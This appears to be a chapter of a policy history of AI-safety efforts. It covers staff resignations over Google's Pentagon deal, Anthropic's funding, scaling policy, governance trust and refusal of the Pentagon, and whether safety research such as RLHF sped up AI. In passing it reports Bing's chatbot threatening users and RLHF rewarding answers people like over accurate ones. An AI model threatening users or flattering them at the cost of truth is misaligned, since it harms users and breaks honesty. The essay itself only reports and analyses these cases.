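Google signed the deal in April, and Turner learned of it from a group chat. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote on X that Google had accepted that it couldn't veto how the military used its models, and had promised to modify safety filters at the government's request. He left on 9 June without another job. Business Today (2026) reported that René Mayrhofer, who directed Android security at Google, also resigned over the deal.

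Turner had heard the argument that ethically minded people should stay at the company to steer it. He asked how they had steered it if they couldn't win a single binding provision here. He concluded that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and eventually laws, because it can't rely on principled people to stand firm.

Turner's campaign is a hard test of staff influence, because a research scientist has no say over government contracts and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing. The campaign may have gained some time, since the New York Times had reported in March that the employees' signatures on the brief made some Pentagon officials wary of relying on Google. Turner infers, but does not know, that Dean never threatened to leave. Dean did leave in August, but no public evidence connects his departure with the deal. Even so, the contract went ahead although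 Turner had months to work, a detailed plan and access to two of the company's most senior scientists, and few employees will ever be better placed to change such a decision.

### Did leaving achieve more than staying?

Staff who left have done more to inform the public and to win employees the freedom to speak. After the exit agreements lapsed, 12 former OpenAI employees filed a court brief in Musk's lawsuit in April 2025, opposing the plan to remove the company from its nonprofit's control. One of them, Todor Markov, called Altman "a person of low integrity" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI dropped that part of the plan the next month. The attorneys general had more power over the outcome, but the brief gave them testimony from people who had worked at OpenAI.

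After resigning, Leike publicly criticized OpenAI. Eleven days later, its board created a Safety and Security Committee, which has since gained the power to hold back models. The timing suggests that the resignations hastened the committee's creation, though OpenAI has not said so. The resignations did not restore the team or secure the chips it had been promised.

Staying has done more to change particular models. The people who tested GPT-4 and GPT-6.1 Astra could not have done so on the same terms from outside the company. Staff who stay can also make outside scrutiny possible, as Korbak did when he helped METR investigate the Hugging Face attack.

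David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major releases and helped to draft the Preparedness Framework. He resigned in autumn 2026 and wrote in The Atlantic that "the time for trial and error is over". Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but found this nearly impossible because the company was moving so fast. He concluded that stronger incentives for safety had to come from outside.

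The public record probably understates what safety staff who stay have achieved, because a harm they prevent rarely becomes public, while a resignation makes headlines. But staff must also have lost many undisclosed arguments over tests and launch dates, so the hidden record is not necessarily better than the public one.

Outside assessors might eventually fill some of these gaps. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, to examine its safety work from within. Altman had promised in September that such evaluators would have "employee-like access". But a critic said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak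 to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

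## Has Anthropic worked as a safety strategy?

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela ran its safety and policy teams. Around the end of 2020 they gave up on steering the company from within, and early in 2021 they founded Anthropic with five colleagues. Dario Amodei has since said that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own. The seven have stayed together, as The Straits Times noted in *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* before the company listed its shares.

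Their plan starts from the claim that some dangers appear only in the most capable models, so a lab has to build such models to study them. It also has to sell them, because nothing else brings in enough money to build the next ones. Amodei hoped this would start a "race to the top". If one lab sold good models and took visible precautions, customers, recruits and regulators would ask its rivals why they didn't do the same.

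Anthropic has certainly reached the frontier. It [held back a chatbot in 2022](Did the community speed up the race it feared?), but its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The case for Anthropic as a safety strategy depends on rivals copying precautions that require them to give something up, which is much less certain.

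### The first investors

Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. Tallinn had justified investing in DeepMind by arguing that he was displacing money from investors indifferent to AI risk. That argument is weaker for Anthropic, because the lead investor in a first round often persuades the others to join.

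Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then one of effective altruism's largest donors, led Anthropic's second funding round in April 2022. It raised $580 million, of which his companies supplied $500 million, or about 70 percent of everything Anthropic had raised by then. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of stealing its customers' money. Amodei has said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold the stake in 2024. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that it was roughly 8 percent of the company and sold for $884 million.

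Google and Amazon then became the main outside investors, and the community's early backers mattered less. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy left Anthropic's board in 2024.

The founders had ties to effective altruism before they started Anthropic. Dario Amodei was an early signatory of the Giving What We Can pledge. Yet in 2025 Daniela Amodei, Holden Karnofsky's wife, told Wired that she didn't identify with the term "effective altruism" and thought it somewhat outdated. Some effective altruists considered this evasive. But a person can share a movement's ideas without wanting its label, and after the FTX scandal any company would have had commercial reasons to keep its distance from the movement.

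In keeping with effective altruism, each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to donate 80 percent of their shares in the company. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion shares among the seven, so the pledges are worth roughly $113 billion at the offering price of $83. That is about 60 times what all funders of AI-risk work together expect to give in 2026. The founders have not said how much will go to AI safety, but even a small part of the total could make many of the organisations that judge Anthropic dependent on the company's success.

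### The promise to stop

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy. METR, then part of the Alignment Research Center, had developed the general idea. Anthropic borrowed its levels from the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and the policy worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic describes a dangerous ability in advance, such as giving someone real help in making a biological weapon.
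2. It tests its models for that ability as they grow, at first after every fourfold increase in effective computing power.
3. If a model has the ability, or if the tests can't rule it out, Anthropic must protect the model better against theft and misuse.
4. If the protections are not ready, Anthropic must wait, both in releasing the model and in training a stronger one.

*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, by itbb, quotes Anthropic as writing that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models outgrew its safeguards. Admirers compared the policy to Ulysses having his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. One longtime critic of the company says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast".

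The policy was never very binding. Anthropic's board could change it after consulting the trust described below, and the original text allowed looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state on course to cause a catastrophe. But the promise was unusual because ordinary commercial competition did not count as an emergency.

The policy had its first serious effect in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons, so it moved the model to the third of its safety levels. It added filters to block dangerous questions and answers, and tightened security around the model. Anthropic took these precautions voluntarily, although the filters required extra computation. A test version earlier that year had increased the computation needed to run a model by about 24 percent, though later versions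 added much less.

Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet. About a week before the release, it changed the policy so that the third level no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems holding the model. Anthropic may have been right that such protection wasn't achievable, but the point of setting a threshold in advance is to avoid revising it when a product is ready to ship.

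### What version 3.0 took out

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Under version 3.0, it no longer promises to stop whenever its safeguards fall behind, and would consider a pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and most of the demanding safeguards are in the second category. In exchange, it publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models, some of which outsiders will review.

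Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors carried on. The company gave other reasons. It often couldn't tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. It doubted any single company could protect a model against the best-equipped states. And it had hoped in 2023 that governments would soon turn such policies into general rules, but few had.

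Kaplan's reason is close to the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. If a careful lab stops and two careless ones don't, the world may well be worse off. But Anthropic knew this in 2023, when it had strong competitors and made the promise anyway. A lab with a long lead hardly needs such a promise, because it can slow down and lose little. The promise mattered most when rivals were close behind, and that is exactly the case for which Anthropic has removed it. Anthropic never announced a pause under the promise in the 29 months it stood.

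Anthropic still showed some restraint after the change. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave the model only to a limited group of companies and other organisations, so that they could repair their systems. This meant giving up sales of its strongest model to the public, at least for a time. Some observers suspected that Anthropic also lacked the computing power to serve everyone, so it may have given up less than it appeared to. OpenAI later considered similar limits for its Astra model.

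### Which labs followed, and what they copied

| Date | Company | Name of its policy |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Preparedness Framework |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework |
| February 2025 | Meta | Frontier AI Framework |
| February 2025 | Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework |
| February 2025 | Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework |
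| August 2025 | xAI | Risk Management Framework |

By the end of 2025, at least 12 companies had published something similar, so the idea has spread further than any other from the community's years inside the labs.

Anthropic shares the credit with governments. Before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to have a safety framework by the following meeting in February 2025, which explains why several policies appeared that month. OpenAI might have published one without Anthropic's example, but Amazon and Meta seem less likely to have done so without the deadline. Still, Anthropic had provided the example that the governments needed.

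Some evidence suggests that real safeguards also spread along with the documents. In July 2025, two months after Anthropic tightened its protections against biological weapons, OpenAI did much the same for ChatGPT Agent, and Google followed in August with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. All three were probably responding to the same growth in their models' abilities. Even so, if one of them had sold such a model without extra filters that summer, it would have had to explain why its two main competitors thought them necessary.

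The promise to stop regardless of what competitors do spread much less. OpenAI tied its requirements to its rivals' conduct in April 2025, and ten months later Anthropic also made its restraint depend on its competitors. The leading labs became more alike on this point because Anthropic changed its position.

### Who can overrule whom

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to avoid the weakness of OpenAI's board. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, but its ordinary shareholders could still replace directors who put the public interest ahead of profit. In 2023 the company gave a special class of stock to five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The stock let them elect one director at first and a majority later.

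The trust was slow to use its powers. The 2024 LessWrong post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* complained that two trustees had left without being replaced, and that Muehlhauser's seat on the board was also empty. The two, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, were the trustees who knew most about AI risk. The trust later appointed Jay Kreps, who ran the software company Confluent, and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as directors.

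The only original trustee left is the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to work at GiveWell, a charity evaluator popular with effective altruists. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the other trustees as Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. One seat is vacant. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former official in Trump's White House.

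The trustees are experienced and independent, and some have resisted political pressure before, but none is an alignment researcher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi calls the trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees who can't judge a safety report themselves must rely on the managers who wrote it, a problem OpenAI's directors also had in 2023.

The stock-market listing changed the balance again. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, sets out five classes of shares.

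| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | At most 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain special matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
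| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The trust elects four of the seven directors, and the founders elect the other three, with one vote each. The founders lose this right once the number of them still at Anthropic has been below three for 90 days, while the trust's right has no expiry date. The trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it can replace directors until a majority is willing to do so.

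On paper, the trust has the stronger position on the board, but it doesn't have final authority. Before the listing, a large enough majority of investors could abolish it. The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried told Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, that he considered this a strength. He compared the trust with the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, whom the ice-cream brand's parent company, Unilever, could not easily remove. In 2021 those directors decided to end sales by the brand's Israeli licensee. Unilever lost billions in market value and then gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Fried argued that guardians who can lose their jobs will avoid going that far.

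Others had worried that Amazon and Google might use the same power to remove the trust if it got in their way. The new structure removes much of that worry because the two companies' Class N shares have no general vote. But by thezvi's reading, the founders can now overrule the trust, which exists to restrain their company, if the employees side with them.

OpenAI's employees overturned the board's decision by threatening to leave, and Anthropic's employees now have a formal vote on some such questions. thezvi adds that their votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, which favours people who care about more than their own wealth. Anthropic's employees might be harder to rally behind a reckless chief executive than OpenAI's were, but they might also trust Amodei so much that they would support him in almost anything. Nobody can know before a real conflict,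 and the trust has never publicly opposed the company's managers.

### Refusing the Pentagon

The clearest test of Anthropic's principles so far was a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which had little to do with the company's scaling policy. In July 2025 Anthropic won a contract with the department worth up to $200 million, and Claude became one of the first advanced models to run on classified networks. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons, but he did not rule them out for the future.

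On 27 February, three days after Anthropic published version 3.0 of its policy, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. The designation threatened Anthropic's sales to every firm that works for the military. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon.

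Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California suspended the designation as probable retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation based on a different law. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a timeline for investors, lists a final ruling for Anthropic in the California case on 27 August.

Anthropic passes the cost test here more clearly than any lab in the earlier cases. It told the court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. The damage was probably smaller, since the company earned $33.24 billion in the first nine months of the year and many people admired its refusal. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store that weekend, but Anthropic could not have counted on that when it refused.

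Anthropic's refusal also does well on the counterfactual test, because other labs faced the same demand. OpenAI accepted it, though it said that its contract and technical controls ruled out similar abuses. Google signed in April, despite Alex Turner's campaign. Who runs a lab can evidently change how it responds to pressure. But because other labs agreed, the refusal fails the test of spread, and the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors.

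Refusing the Pentagon does not show that Anthropic's founders would also stop training a dangerous model. Anthropic lost a customer, but the refusal did not slow work on the next version of Claude. A pause in training would let competitors get ahead, and that same week Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to accept falling behind.

### Asking for rules

A lab that can't stop on its own should want laws that make every lab stop, but Anthropic's record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Anthropic objected to letting the state punish a company before any harm had happened. After lawmakers weakened the bill, Amodei wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, and the governor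 vetoed it.

A year later Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which became one of the first [laws built on the labs' own safety policies](What has the movement won from governments since 2022?). It gave up little, because the law mainly requires large developers to publish a safety policy, which Anthropic already had, and to report serious incidents. Anthropic was braver in June 2025, when it opposed a proposed ten-year federal ban on state AI laws. Much of the industry wanted the ban, and so did powerful people in the administration that Anthropic hoped to sell to.

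Anthropic has also campaigned for strict controls on selling advanced chips to China. That policy would slow some of its competitors but not Anthropic, so supporting it is little evidence that the company would accept limits on itself. On the evidence so far, Anthropic supports more regulation than its main rivals do, and it supports disclosure rules more readily than rules that could stop a product. In September 2026 Amodei [called for the industry to slow down](Have employees' collective protests changed what the labs do?), but thezvi reads the prospectus as clear that Anthropic will not do most of this alone.

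### An outside grade

The Future of Life Institute publishes an AI Safety Index that compares the labs. For the December 2025 edition, its staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. They used public documents and a voluntary company questionnaire. Eight independent experts then graded each company in each area. The overall score is an average on the American grading scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

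| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) |

Anthropic came first each time, but its lead over the next company shrank from 0.58 points to 0.36. A race to the top should narrow the lead in this way, but the panel and the indicators also changed between editions, and companies may have learned how to answer the questionnaire. In December 2025, no company got more than a D in existential safety, which covers whether a company has a credible plan for controlling AI smarter than people.

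The index rewards published policies and openness, which are easier to observe than whether a company would sacrifice a product. The institute is also not entirely neutral, since it campaigns against the race to build superintelligence and its co-founder Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round. The campaign could bias it against Anthropic and the investment could bias it in Anthropic's favor, but outside experts gave the grades. The scores above also predate version 3.0 and the Pentagon dispute, so they can't show how a panel would weigh one against the other.

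### A faster race or a safer one?

Anthropic's harshest critics think it has made the danger worse by adding a very capable competitor, and they feel misled. When Anthropic claimed in March 2024 that Claude 3 beat GPT-4 on standard tests, people who had spoken with its leaders, including Moskovitz, recalled being told that it would not push the frontier forward. No such written promise is public, and the founders may have described an intention that others heard as a commitment. But Anthropic's early funders and employees had reason to expect a more cautious company than it is now. According to thezvi, Anthropic now tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, a process Yudkowsky has feared since before the company existed.

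Anthropic's defenders can answer that the other labs would have built these systems anyway, and that each of them now has a safety framework and filters against biological weapons. They can add that researchers at those labs can now move to Anthropic, as Jan Leike and John Schulman did from OpenAI. An employer may treat its safety staff better if it knows they can leave for a competitor, although OpenAI also lost two of its most senior critics this way.

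The fairest comparison is with a world in which the seven founders stayed at OpenAI. They might have supported Toner and McCauley in 2023 and changed the result, or they might equally have lost the argument over computing power, as Superalignment did, and then left one by one. The Pentagon dispute favours the decision to leave, since dissidents inside OpenAI could hardly have refused the department's terms. The decision's effect on the speed of AI development counts against it, and could outweigh everything else.

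Anthropic's safeguards have proved more durable than its promises. Its filters against weapons are still in use and rivals have similar ones, but its commitment to pause lasted less than two and a half years. This matters because Amodei made a new promise on the day of the listing. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, he said Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure. He did not say what test result would make the company stop, or who could hold him to the promise.

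Anthropic can afford to keep that promise for a while. It has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, or about 13 years of revenue at its latest quarterly rate. But only $69.8 billion is due within 12 months, and the cash it held in September plus the money from the listing is more than three times that, so it could stop training for months without running out of money. But its own policy would no longer require it to stop if a competitor were close behind.

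## Did the community speed up the race it feared?

Landau-Taylor goes further than Anthropic's critics, who accuse one company of adding to the race, and accuses the whole community of starting it. People who warned that superintelligence would be all-powerful were also telling ambitious entrepreneurs that it was possible, and some of those entrepreneurs decided to build it. The community's donors then funded them, and from 2015 its conference organizers invited them to speak and recruit. Landau-Taylor compares this to environmentalists who fought nuclear power and got coal-burning power stations.

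He says the outcome was easy to foresee. In 2013, by his account, he asked two leading rationalists, one of them the head of MIRI, whether publicity about the danger might inspire people to speed up the research. Both knew the argument and thought it plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh the harm. He expects the movement to repeat the mistake now that it is [trying to persuade governments](What has the movement won from governments since 2022?).

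Landau-Taylor sees no good reason to think superintelligence is near. His charge that the community sped up the race is more serious for people who expect superintelligence soon, because they believe the race could kill everyone. But his evidence is mostly the order of events, which doesn't show that the community caused the race to speed up. A donor sped it up only if the lab would otherwise have started later or stayed smaller, and a researcher who improved a model sped it up only if nobody else would soon have done the same.

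### Would the labs have found other backers?

Peter Thiel supplied most of DeepMind's first money, and Hassabis spent a year arranging to meet him, which suggests that few other investors were interested in 2010. That changed in 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network. Google bought their company within months. This success would have drawn money into AI even if Yudkowsky had been unknown. Without Thiel, DeepMind might have raised its money two or three years later, or its founders might have gone to work for Google. This is a guess, because nobody has published a list of the investors who turned Hassabis down.

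OpenAI's first backers would have been harder to replace. OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product, so an ordinary investor had nothing to gain from it. Musk and Altman started it because they believed that AI would be immensely powerful and that Google shouldn't control it. The AI-risk community had done a lot to spread the first of those beliefs. The community's money mattered less at the beginning, since Musk could have paid the early bills alone and Open Philanthropy's $30 million came more than a year later.

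The two cases are also connected, since OpenAI was partly a response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. If Thiel's money was decisive for DeepMind, the people who brought him and Hassabis together also unintentionally helped create OpenAI.

### Who made the models so large?

Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Alec Radford at OpenAI used it for the first GPT a year later, for reasons unrelated to alignment. Safety researchers then became closely involved. Dario Amodei, who led safety teams at OpenAI, wanted a language model good enough for people to discuss human values with it and correct it, so he worked with Radford on GPT-2.

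In her history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao writes that Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 specialised chips, at a time when a few dozen counted as a lot. Amodei wanted to use all of them at once to train GPT-3, while some colleagues preferred to scale up gradually. He argued that OpenAI should build the model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, so that it would have time to work on safety while it was ahead. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020, soon after announcing it. Amodei was right that a lead can provide time for safety work, but he didn't control how the company used its lead.

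A rough way to measure how far OpenAI was ahead is to compare the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model.

| Date | Model | Developer | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 | OpenAI | 0.12 billion |
| October 2018 | BERT | Google | 0.34 billion |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | OpenAI | 1.5 billion |
| October 2019 | T5 | Google | 11 billion |
| February 2020 | Turing-NLG | Microsoft | 17 billion |
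| May 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion |

The larger of Google's two models in the table came a year after the smaller one and has about 32 times as many parameters. At that pace, Google would have matched GPT-3's size by about August 2020, but it didn't announce LaMDA, a chatbot model with up to 137 billion parameters, until May 2021. Google was also experimenting with much larger models that use only a small fraction of their parameters for each word, so it was still interested in size. OpenAI's lead was therefore between a few months and a year or more. Even this range is uncertain, because Google's researchers had seen GPT-2 and could learn from it.

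OpenAI was willing to pay for a model like GPT-3 early. Computing power was not the main obstacle. The amount used in the largest training runs had been doubling about every six months since 2010, so any big technology company could have afforded a GPT-3 within a few years. Jeff Dean urged Google to pool its computing power for a single giant model, but Hao reports that the company's leaders agreed only after ChatGPT alarmed them. She concludes that no other company or investor was ready to spend on that scale before then.

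Google already had working chatbots before ChatGPT came out. In 2022, one of its engineers became convinced that one of them, LaMDA, was sentient. So when one critic within the community guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, that is probably too high. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told Patel that Google's chatbots were good at conversation but mostly took on personas for fun, and couldn't help a programmer tidy up code. Having built LaMDA, Google could probably have closed that gap in a year or two if it had wanted to.

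Safety researchers also spread the idea of building larger models beyond OpenAI. In January 2020 Amodei, Jared Kaplan and two other future founders of Anthropic helped write a paper on "scaling laws", which showed how reliably a language model improves with more data, parameters and computing power. Any competitor could read it. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling up language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them. In a 2023 interview with Fortune, Amodei said his group had been "among the first believers" that adding computing power would keep improving models.

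This is the best evidence for Landau-Taylor's charge, and it concerns safety researchers' own work more than donations. But Radford, Sutskever, Brockman and Altman also wanted larger models. Without Amodei, OpenAI would probably still have built something like GPT-3, though it might have been smaller or come a year later.

### How human feedback works

Critics who say that safety research itself sped up AI usually point to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward, but nobody can write a formula that measures how helpful an answer is.

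In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI systems without a formula for the goal. They wanted to teach machines goals that are too complicated to write down, using little enough human feedback to be practical. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and chose the clip they preferred. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. Across the experiments, people had to judge less than 1 percent of what the systems did.

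OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT in the same basic way:

1. Human trainers write sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the model learns to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to the same message, and trainers rank them by quality.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these rankings to give each answer a score.
4. The chatbot writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

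The reward model usually learns its scores from pairs of answers, using this formula:

*chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))*

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that a trainer prefers A is 50 percent. The chance rises to about 73 percent if A scores 1 point more than B, and to 88 percent if it scores 2 points more. Engineers adjust the reward model until these predictions match the trainers' choices as closely as possible. In the last step, they also penalise the chatbot for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, because it might otherwise find strange answers that the reward model overrates.

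The method teaches a model to produce answers that people like, which may not be the best answers. OpenAI admitted that ChatGPT was wordy partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked thorough. The training also had no source of truth to check answers against, and ChatGPT sometimes made plausible but false statements.

OpenAI had already tried the method on a model called InstructGPT. In early 2022 its researchers reported that people preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. The small model was better at doing what people asked, which is what most customers pay for, though it contained no more knowledge than the large one. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2 percent of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

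### Weeks or months?

Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), a few weeks after ChatGPT became famous. He argued that researchers have to try the simple solution before they can study how it fails, and that many more ambitious alignment methods use the same parts. He also thought RLHF had so far had little effect on profits, since companies could get nearly the same result by training a model on good examples, and that someone would have developed it anyway as it became more valuable.

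He did accept some responsibility. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had put him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not among the top ten. He estimated that the work brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

An astonished critic in the comments thought that RLHF was almost the only real difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had caused about $10 billion of additional investment in AI. Christiano replied that people had underestimated language models for two years and would have realized this soon, by GPT-4's release at the latest. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mostly because it was a free chatbot that anyone could use.

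The two men disagreed less than this exchange suggests. The critic put total investment in AI in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so his figure of $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which Christiano was happy to accept. Christiano guessed that the release of ChatGPT had brought human-level AI one to four weeks closer. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly into building such AI and would attract more competitors.

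They also argued about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT. OpenAI had sold developers two similar models, one trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the RLHF model was only modestly better. Another reader had found the earlier model unimpressive in small conversational tests, while ChatGPT seemed much better to him on the day it came out. The critic also pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users and which one observer guessed had been trained without RLHF. If so, training without RLHF had given Microsoft a product it could hardly sell. Others thought Microsoft might have trained it badly.

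Schulman's account lies between the two. He told Patel that an outsider with access to the underlying model could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. This would have taken several rounds of people correcting the model's answers, which he called "non-trivial". RLHF therefore probably saved OpenAI some months of work and gave it a better product, but the chatbot didn't depend on it completely.

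Christiano thought that without his own work on RLHF, Schulman would have invented it or found something just as good. The critic answered that Schulman also cared about safety, so his case didn't show what an indifferent company would do. A lab that had developed RLHF independently, with no links to Christiano's circle, would be a stronger example, but there was no obvious one in 2022. Anthropic's team had come from OpenAI, and Irving had helped build DeepMind's Sparrow, a research chatbot trained on human feedback.

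A third commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had achieved nothing, and if not, he had sped up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters even if it would have happened eventually. That is right, but if he claims two extra years of research on RLHF's weaknesses, he must also accept that companies got the method two years sooner.

### The chatbot Anthropic didn't release

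OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By January it had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at the bank UBS could not recall a consumer app that had grown faster. Fortune compared it to the iPod, which set off a boom even though it wasn't the first digital music player. Google's leaders declared a "code red" and later merged their two main AI labs. Chinese companies and investors also began to pay for giant models.

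Anthropic could have released a chatbot before ChatGPT came out. It had about 50 employees and had finished training Claude, which it has said it did in the spring of 2022. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* dates Amodei's decision to hold Claude back to that summer, about three months before ChatGPT's release. Amodei feared that releasing Claude would set off a race. He told Perrigo in 2024 that the decision was probably right but "not totally clear-cut". In a later interview, reported by NDTV, he said the world had probably "gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably lost the lead in consumer AI as a result.

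Anthropic gave up something very valuable by delaying Claude's release, and there is little reason to doubt that Amodei did it out of caution. But the delay could last only until another company released a chatbot, and no rival followed Anthropic's example. Anthropic began selling Claude in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and what the public could already use had narrowed.

The delay may have been worth even less than Amodei thinks. One LessWrong commenter claimed that OpenAI employees had learned what Claude could do, and saw about a 30 percent chance that this helped inspire ChatGPT. Schulman's account makes that less likely. He recalled that his team had worked on a chat assistant for most of 2022, after an earlier project that answered questions using a web browser. News of Claude might still have made OpenAI more eager to launch.

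The two chatbots are weak evidence that a boom was bound to come in 2022 or soon after, because the people who built them were former colleagues using methods they had developed together at OpenAI. Google's LaMDA is better evidence that someone else would have built one, but Google showed no hurry to release it.

### Who is ahead, and how much they care

Shifting AI progress by a few months may matter less than changing who leads, especially if early delays lead to little useful safety research. Christiano thinks slower progress before 2022 might even have made things worse, because unused chips would have allowed a faster burst of progress later.

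That argument assumes that the supply of chips doesn't depend on demand, but orders from AI companies encouraged Nvidia to make more. Altman made the same argument for starting early in February 2023. He later sought huge investments in new chip factories, which would have undone the benefit he had described.

Without OpenAI and Anthropic, Google would probably have led by a wide margin. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a big lead and few competitors both make a race safer. Google was slow to release its chatbots, but more to protect its reputation and search business than out of fear of extinction, and that caution might not have lasted. If another company had led, it could have been one like Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, dismissed fears of extinction.

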